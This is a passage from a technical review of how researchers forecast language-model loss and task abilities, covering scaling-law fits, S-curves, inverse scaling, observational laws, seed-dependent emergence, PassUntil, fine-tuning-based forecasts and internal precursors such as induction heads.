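| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, so four random attempts have about a 28% chance of including one that good. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of settings came that close, and the chance rises to about 73%. An experimenter who tries four settings at every size will often miss the best loss for small models but come close to it for larger ones, and the points will not lie on a smooth curve.

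Thorough tuning of small models takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at the smallest size uses less than half a percent of the compute for that one large run. Other choices mattered less. Different ways of counting parameters gave similar laws, for instance, although lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98%.

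Long extrapolations are risky even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs at sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. As N and D grow, the two penalty terms shrink towards zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of E. But E is hard to estimate from small models because their penalties are large.

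Extrapolation can also magnify measurement errors. Suppose a forecaster plots the logarithm of loss above E against the logarithm of compute and draws a straight line through two measurements a factor of ten apart. If the smaller run's plotted value is off by 0.01 and the larger run's is exact, the line will be off by 0.03 when extended another factor of 1,000. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend allocating tuning effort according to how much an error at each scale would affect the final prediction.

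Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two transformer designs shows how much can depend on E. One design, "pre-norm", rescales the numbers passing through the network before each block of computation, and the other, "post-norm", rescales them afterwards. Post-norm is predicted to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested if each design has its own value of E, but pre-norm stays ahead if they share one. The researchers favour pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they could measure and was easier to tune. This is a sensible judgement, but the extrapolated curves could not have settled it.

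Different constants in the formula can also fit the same data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of training runs, fitted the standard formula in the usual way and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. To reach a given loss, a developer would need 14 to 146 times as much compute under the least optimistic curve as under the most optimistic one, depending on the series.

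Part of that spread arose because the usual search procedure missed the best fit by between 2% and 180% on these series. Better searching does not remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of almost 75.

These factors matter less if the goal is only to predict the loss. Under the corrected constants, multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 14 would lower its loss by about 0.06, so a forecast can be nearly right about the loss and badly wrong about the compute needed to reach it. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method gives the full range of losses that near-best fits allow, and publishing such a range would be better than publishing a single curve.

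### Turning loss into a task score

An error of a few hundredths in the loss may or may not matter, depending on the task. On many tests, scores stay near the level of guessing at high loss, rise steeply over some range and level off near the maximum. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, describes this pattern. For an invented test with four options per question, it might be

score = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^((L − 1.90)/0.02)).

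At a loss of 1.90, the score is halfway between guessing and perfection. Suppose that a forecaster always predicts a loss that is 0.02 too low, an error of about 1%:

| Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.02 | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| 1.90 | 1.92 | 62.5% | 45.2% |
| 1.80 | 1.82 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The same error in loss shifts the forecast by less than one percentage point at either end of the curve and by 17 points in the middle. The forecast is therefore least reliable where the model is acquiring the ability, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. The example also assumes that the forecaster knows the curve exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate where it bends from the small models' scores, which is impossible if they all score at chance.

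OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public test of such forecasts. To predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on, the company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where C is compute and c plays the role of E. None of the smaller models had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

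OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law directly to the smaller models' success rates, without first predicting loss. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It reported that its predictions were accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

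The coding forecast was a real achievement, but a narrow one. The fit used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which doesn't determine the share of problems the model would solve. Two problems with success rates of 1% and 100% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 10% each, but the average success rates are about 50% and 10%.

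*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-stage method to forecast the score of its 405-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the right answers. It used this loss instead of general pretraining loss because it is closer to what the test measures. It then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to accuracy and extended the forecast to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

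Two things made the Llama 3 forecast easier. First, the researchers included the older and larger Llama 2 models when they fitted the S-curve, so they did not have to infer its upper part from small runs. A developer whose new model goes well beyond every earlier one can't fill in the upper part this way. Second, strong models already scored close to the maximum on ARC Challenge, where GPT-4 had scored 96%. An error in the predicted loss probably changes the score very little near the maximum, as in the invented example.

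### Tasks that do not follow the trend

OpenAI cited GPT-4's result on a task called "hindsight neglect" as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

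The task came from a competition to find "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse. Ian McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, discuss the reversals in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They were unsure whether GPT-4 should count as part of the same series as its predecessors, which was reasonable because OpenAI disclosed so little about its training. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), by Jason Wei and co-authors, reports the same pattern in other models. Scores on six of the competition's eleven tasks fell and then recovered once the models were large enough.

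A likely explanation is that these tasks also contain an easier task that leads to wrong answers. A small model can do neither. A medium-sized model learns only the easier one, so it is wrong more often than a model that guesses. A large enough model can recognise the intended task and do it. If the forecaster's models all lie on the falling part of the curve, their scores won't show that performance will improve in larger models.

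Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse, as it did on a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which text that the model is supposed to process contains instructions it should ignore. This matters for safety because a developer who tested only small models would have concluded that larger models resist prompt injection better. The trend also depends on how the prompt is written. Wei and co-authors found that adding one worked example to the prompt made the performance curve for every inverse-scaling task either flat or U-shaped.

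Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, investigated how common such irregularities are. They reexamined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who had modeled task scores as a linear function of a transformed loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed this relationship closely. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to reveal one.

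Some tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable. A task on which performance jumps may follow an S-curve, as in the Llama 3 forecast, though fitting the curve requires results from models near the bend. Other failures may come from testing too narrow a range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues' data covered a wider range of losses and showed a clearer trend. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better methods may improve on it.

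Their other results are harder to dismiss. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down trend in the other, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison, even though the models and their scores stayed the same. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

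Researchers have looked for better predictors of benchmark scores than general loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the accuracy of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, over the course of its training. On ARC Challenge, a curve fitted to loss was off by about 13 percentage points, an S-curve fitted to training steps by 7, and a measure built from the model's predictions of individual tokens by only 2. On the easier ARC questions, however, loss was off by less than a point and the new measure by about 5. The best predictor evidently depends on the task, and a forecaster may not know which one to trust until the large model exists.

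### Why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict

Many of these tests are multiple-choice, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain why scores on them are hard to extrapolate. A larger model can assign more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong option has risen even more.

Changes in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out over a long test. Suppose the right answer gets 40% on every question and the most likely wrong option gets 35% on average. If that wrong option gets 35% every time, the model scores 100%. If it gets 50% on half the questions and 20% on the rest, the model scores 50%. A forecaster who knows only the averages can't tell which score the model will get.

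Schaeffer and colleagues found that, as compute increased, the models they studied tended to give more probability to wrong options as well as right ones, perhaps because a better model identifies more answers as plausible. They propose fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but did not establish that this would work. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and that much noise makes extrapolation difficult.

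This problem particularly affects the second step of the Llama 3 method. Meta first predicted the loss on right answers, which scales smoothly, then used a curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The curve holds only if the probability that models assign to the wrong options keeps changing with scale as it did in the models used for the fit.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting task performance reliably as a continuing challenge, even though researchers have tried more complex curves and intermediate measures of loss. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions. The controls are probably important, because a developer who changes the training data or method between the small models and the large one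 no longer has a single trend to extend.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes break the connection between loss and ability. They analysed more than 6,000 saved copies of models and varied one factor at a time: the pretraining data, the way models divide text into tokens, the architecture, model size, the amount of text a model can consider at once and the details of the training algorithm. For each combination they plotted loss on general text against loss on the right answers of nine tests, and they found that a curve of this form usually fitted well:

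task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and the task, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and just removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly. The other changes made little difference, including switching from a transformer to Mamba, an architecture that works quite differently. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should have about the same loss on the tests, whatever their size or design.

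This helps explain the reversals in the 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho, since the models compared there were trained on different data. It also supports the finding of Du and colleagues, described in the previous section, that models of different sizes, all trained on one mixture of text, had equal scores at equal loss.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the right answers, not accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss followed the curve as closely as on any other test. The problems that Schaeffer and colleagues found with wrong options can still make a score hard to predict from that loss. Lourie and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence in their 2026 experiments, which plotted accuracy against pretraining loss on several tasks that even small models can partly do. The pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same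 curve.

Models with equal loss can have equal abilities even if only 39% of tasks scale predictably. For a given dataset, a single curve connects loss to ability, but that curve can bend, fall or jump at losses that no existing model has reached. A developer choosing between two designs only needs to know that the curve exists, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute will also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute. Predicting what the next model will be able to do also requires knowing the curve's shape. The connection applies only to pretrained models, since reinforcement learning can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

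### Fitting one curve across many existing models

An outside forecaster can't usually train a series of small models, and most published model families contain only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) got around this by combining the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, so a few numbers could summarise most of the results. One number, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%.

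Within each family, these summary numbers rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute, because some had better data or methods. Ruan and colleagues' model has two parts:

S = θ × log C + ν,

score on a new task = 1/(1 + e^−(β·S + α)).

S is a model's set of summary numbers, and C is its compute. The constants θ and ν depend on the model family, while β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. The second line is another S-curve, with general ability as its input instead of loss. Because all the families share this curve, a forecaster can fit it to dozens of models instead of a handful.

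Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the weaker models and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With so many models, the apparent jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves, and the researchers could often predict where scores would rise using only models that scored slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, as expected when model families differ in efficiency.

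The method also worked for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. On two collections of agent tasks, the researchers held out the best models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from weaker ones. The predictions relied heavily on programming ability. But the held-out group contained only the top tenth of the models on each test, so there were only a handful of successful predictions.

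Better evidence comes from forecasts that Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024. Four months later, they checked the forecasts against 20 models that had since become available, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up. Because the results did not exist when the forecasts were published, the researchers could not have adjusted their curves to fit them, an advantage over most studies in this field.

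Forecasting an unbuilt model this way is harder than predicting a missing score for a finished one. A forecaster can measure a finished model's summary numbers by running a few standard tests, but has to calculate a planned model's from compute, which requires knowing how efficient the new family will be. Improving the training data changes that efficiency, perhaps by an amount nobody knows until training is under way. The method also assumes that a new task depends on the same few abilities as the old tests. It can extend to agents because programming tests already measure part of what agents need, but the summary numbers would not reflect an ability that has little to do with any existing test.

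## Detecting abilities that smaller models do not yet show

When all the smaller models score at chance, a forecaster has no trend to extend and must look for other signs that an ability is coming. Which signs are useful depends on why an ability can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth loss curve is the average of many jumps. In their account, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model either has or lacks each one. Models first learn the quanta that help with the largest share of the text. With more parameters or more data, they also learn quanta that help with less of it.

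The mathematics is short. Suppose that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1), where α is positive,

so that a few skills come up constantly and most are rare. Suppose also that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the text that calls for it. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of about

L(n) ≈ L∞ + c × n^−α,

where c is a constant and L∞ is the loss of a model with every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss falls as a power law in size. That is the pattern researchers see in real scaling laws, even though every skill in this account arrives all at once.

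Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in small networks by training them on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input named one subtask and gave 100 random bits, and the network had to say whether the number of ones among three of those bits, chosen separately for each subtask, was odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the hundredth subtask came up about once in 1,800 inputs. Learning it cut the loss on those inputs from about 0.69, the result of guessing, to almost zero, but lowered the average loss by only about 0.0004. As networks or datasets grew, the average loss fell smoothly, while the loss on each subtask stayed at the level of guessing and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks.

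The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of public language models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because some number of hidden skills could explain almost any curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still relies on the hypothesis to explain why a larger model gains less when data is scarce: repeating the same text supplies no new examples of rare skills.

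If Michaud and colleagues are right, abilities appear suddenly but are predictable in principle. A skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data, so a forecaster who knew how often each skill came up could work out when a model would learn it. Nobody knows these frequencies for real text, and the order in which models learn skills may depend on more than frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence, from copies of language models saved during training, that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

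### Combining skills

Many useful tasks need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) model text as a collection of passages that each require a few randomly chosen skills, and measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about the passages. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader needs to know something about councils and demonstrations to say who feared violence. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on a question that a person would answer with certainty.

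Arora and Goyal argue that mistakes of this kind depend on the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the minimum that even a perfect predictor would have. Under the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold cuts the avoidable loss by about half but lowers the total loss only slightly.

From these assumptions, they proved that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. A model that could handle even a tenth of those combinations must have learned most of the ones it handled without seeing an example. If that is right, a developer can't rule out an ability just because the training data contains no example of it, and a model may gain many combined abilities at about the same time.

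The proof assumes that skills occur together at random and that mistakes on the questions closely track the avoidable loss. It describes average competence over all combinations of skills, which Arora and Goyal expect to improve gradually, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict the size at which a model will manage a particular combination.

### Learning which earlier tokens matter

Baherwani and colleagues studied sudden learning in more detail. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that each determine how much the model draws on every earlier token. The study used Pythia, a family of small public models, in five sizes with ten random seeds each. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

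The sequence task needs at least two attention heads working together. One attends to the token just before the current one, and another uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Neither is enough alone, which helps explain why the ability appears abruptly. When the researchers imposed attention patterns from later in training on an earlier copy of the model, the probability of the right answer rose further as they included more heads, up to 16.

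They then trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the input bits. With 8 input bits, the network learned the task however large the subset was. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps, unless each output bit depended on one input bit or on all of them. In a version with 16 input bits, the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits, and the network learned the task almost immediately, so the difficulty lay in finding the relevant bits, not in the computation.

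Adding attention heads usually helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is another chance to find the right pattern. The tasks were elementary and the models small, so the results don't show that attention patterns delay abilities such as planning a cyberattack. They do suggest why luck would matter, since a search can succeed early in one training run and late, or never, in another.

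### When the outcome depends on the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that making a model larger may mainly improve its odds of learning certain abilities. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a general method. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes became the larger cluster.

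The models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Successes first appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high. The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

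An average over such runs may not describe any single model. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The English rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different answers on the test sentences. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model using the simpler rule would begin with "Doesn't". A model that consistently follows the English rule scores 100%, and one that consistently follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

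In one set of 80 runs, accuracy averaged 68.8%, but the scores clustered near 0% and 100%. If 55 models scored 100% and 25 scored 0%, the average would be 68.75%, and no model would score within 30 percentage points of it. The average can also hide differences in behavior between shallower and deeper models. Three-layer models all tended to score around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently, while six-layer models mostly scored 100% or 0%.

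A developer who can afford only one large run gets one draw from this distribution. In the 55-to-25 example, a useful forecast would be a 69% chance of near-perfect accuracy and a 31% chance of almost total failure. A forecast of 69% accuracy would be wrong either way. The developer would need safeguards ready for near-perfect accuracy without basing its business plans on it.

Training one model at each smaller size does not solve the problem. Suppose that the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes. A developer with one model per size could see any of the following:

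| Apparent result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ability present at all four sizes | 3% |
| Ability first appears at the second size and stays | 24% |
| Ability first appears at the third size and stays | 36% |
| Ability appears only at the fourth size | 15% |
| Ability absent at all four sizes | 1% |
| Ability present at one size but absent at a larger one | 21% |

Most of these look like a sudden threshold, and about a fifth look as though a larger model lost the ability, but all come from the same steady rise in the odds. Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect on a counting task. As the models became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered, although the models that succeeded kept getting better. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

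The best of many small runs may therefore be more informative to a forecaster than their average. If 5% of small runs learn an ability, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten runs and 95% with 59. A single success would show that models of that size can learn the ability, so a larger one may well learn it too.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. To avoid training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training. They did this 80 times with a mixture in which 10% of the text came from the MMLU exam. The versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a cluster near 0%, which did not give valid multiple-choice answers, and a cluster at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or better. The training loss varied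 smoothly between runs, without clusters, so it did not reveal the split. This experiment mostly shows that relearning an answer format can depend on luck. Nobody knows how many abilities of a leading model would change if its developer repeated the whole run with another random seed.

### Making many attempts at each question

Researchers can look for an ability in several ways before a model shows it on an ordinary test. They can have a model attempt each question many times, or separate easy questions from hard ones, both of which require only existing models. They can also fine-tune a model, which requires some extra training, or watch for an internal precursor, which requires many training runs and knowledge of how the ability works.

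A model that fails a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The tester samples and checks the model's answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers stopped at 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as around 1 in 100,000.

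They then assumed that the success rate P rises with the number of parameters N according to

P(N) = exp(−c × N^−α),

which is essentially the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain apparent jumps. It makes ln(−ln P) a straight line when plotted against ln N, so a forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it. Suppose that a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one ten times as large succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then gives 1.6% for the next tenfold increase in size and 8% for the one after that.

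Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on code mixed with other text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted either a single trend to the whole test or a separate trend to each question:

| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from one trend | Forecast from separate trends |
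|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval programming problems, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval programming problems, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, mixed text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emoji, mixed text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Separate trends did better on three of the four, because easy and hard questions improve at different rates. The small models hardly ever solved some of the hard questions, so the researchers estimated the success rate on these from the loss on the right answer. The forecast of 5.99% was almost exact, but the one for the film task was about 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, since training data grew in proportion to size.

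The procedure is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses are so common that a success reveals little. Lucky guesses can also mislead on open questions, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words such as "it". The tester also needs a quick and reliable way to check an enormous number of answers, which is feasible when the answers are computer programs that can be tested automatically but not when they are plans that an expert has to read.

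Some abilities grow faster than the formula allows, which is a more serious problem for safety. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success accelerated as models grew, so a straight line fitted to the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. The researchers could fit a more complicated curve only after seeing the results. They suggest that a second, better internal mechanism takes over in larger models, but their only evidence is that a curve based on this idea fits well.

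### Separating easy questions from hard ones

On a multiple-choice test, a flat average may hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 public models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They ranked the questions by difficulty, measured by how much probability models below the apparent threshold gave to the right option. As models got larger, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. The average barely moved until both groups were improving, and then it rose sharply.

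One hard question is about the direction in which heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They had apparently learned enough to complete the usual statement about heat but overlooked the "doesn't". This resembles the previous section's explanation for inverse scaling, in which a model first learns an easier task that leads to wrong answers.

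Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the threshold.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, with shapes that allow for the expected rises and falls.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take their average.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using the relationship between the two measures in the smaller models.

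On MMLU, this method predicted the sharp rise, but an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models did not. On a set of arithmetic problems, the S-curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

These forecasts were easier than a real one would be. Wu and Lo identified each threshold by eye after seeing the larger models' scores, then fitted the curves to every model below it. For MMLU, the threshold was about 3 × 10^22 operations. A forecaster who had only seen flat scores would not know whether they were about to rise or would stay flat until compute had increased another hundredfold. The forecaster would also have to choose the shapes of the curves before seeing the results. Wu and Lo used a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy group, which can change direction up to four times and may rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data.

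Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo scored the answers and sorted the questions. They rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one. Without this step, the temporary declines disappeared on the arithmetic problems and on a set of questions in Persian. Sorting by the small models' own results can also make a question look easy when those models only got it right by luck. In Wu and Lo's example of an easy question, about the share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, small models gave the four options 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in the order listed. The right answer came first, so the models may have been favouring earlier options without knowing anything about the subject. Sorting questions by difficulty is still an easy way to look for changes that a flat overall score hides, but a forecaster should check that the trends also appear in models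 whose results were not used for the sorting.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task can make it succeed where prompting fails. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used this to estimate when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Performance on a task began to rise at a higher pretraining loss than with prompting, meaning in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier the rise began.

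They described performance as

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where L is the pretraining loss. The score stays at a floor of B until the loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^γ + C,

where k, γ and C are constants. A forecaster fine-tunes weak models on several amounts of data, fits the two formulas together, and then reduces D to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. The resulting value of E is the loss at which a model should start to succeed with prompting alone.

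Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the larger ones. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked. Compared with the most capable model used in the fit, the first model to show the ability had used:

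- 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU;
- 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- 2.3 times as much on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical;
- 1.9 times as much on CommonsenseQA.

These distances are modest compared with OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, which covered a factor of 1,000, though only for problems that small models sometimes solved. The margin of 0.1 is also generous. Under the corrected scaling law in the previous section, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters with a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.1 and takes 4.3 times the compute. The comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA used different data, but it suggests that a forecast could miss by nearly the whole distance and still count as a success. Many of the forecasts made with all the small copies were much closer than that.

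Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder problem, predicting when Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three public models almost always failed, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No public Llama 2 model is that large, so the forecast remains untested.

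Fine-tuning needs many separate runs and suitable training examples, often at least a few hundred. It can also raise scores for trivial reasons. On GSM8K, a model can get 2.6% right by always giving the most common answer from the training examples, so Snell and colleagues added a term to account for this higher minimum score. They do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. They expect the method to be less reliable for software agents, which may have to combine many skills that a narrow set of examples doesn't teach.

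### Watching for an internal precursor

If researchers know which internal mechanism an ability depends on, they can watch for an early part of that mechanism during training. This lets them predict when the ability will appear within one run, whereas the other methods predict which larger model will have it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested the idea on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues also studied. The early part was an attention head that attends to the previous token.

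Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models formed the precursor in almost the same order as they acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change had practically begun.

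The models were quite similar, which limits how much this result can show. Always guessing step 6,500 would never have been off by more than 900 steps. Howe's forecasts were more precise. Howe used half of the models to calibrate a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it for all 15 of the others. Howe then committed to the rule before training models with new settings, and the ability appeared within the interval for 10 out of 10 wider models and 9 out of 10 models trained on a different language.

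To check whether the warning sign also appears when the ability isn't coming, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction. Some were trained without repeated sequences, and others had only one layer, which is too few. The rule gave no false alarms for these models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. All ten models that could not learn induction in this language still formed the precursor, so the rule gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule also required a slight improvement in the models' behaviour at the same moment. It gave no false alarms and, in ten models that did learn induction, predicted the order perfectly.

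How far ahead the warning comes also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between precursor and ability 2.27 times as long, so a rule that the ability appears 975 steps after the precursor would have failed. Howe found that a ratio worked better: the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. For a warning at step 5,000, this ratio predicts the ability at around step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right for all five models in a further test at a new learning rate.

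For a leading model, the main obstacle is that researchers know the precursors of very few abilities. Induction is a simple skill that they have studied for years, but nobody has identified a comparable precursor of deception or of skill at designing pathogens. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it would have to calibrate the rule on smaller models and hope that it carried over. Public models offer limited support for the rule. The precursor appeared before the ability in three model families, and an early copy of OLMo-2, one of the three, had the precursor but not the ability. But the gaps between saved copies were too wide to test precise forecasts. Even a reliable warning would come after training had started, so it could help the company prepare tests or decide to stop the run, but not decide whether to begin it.

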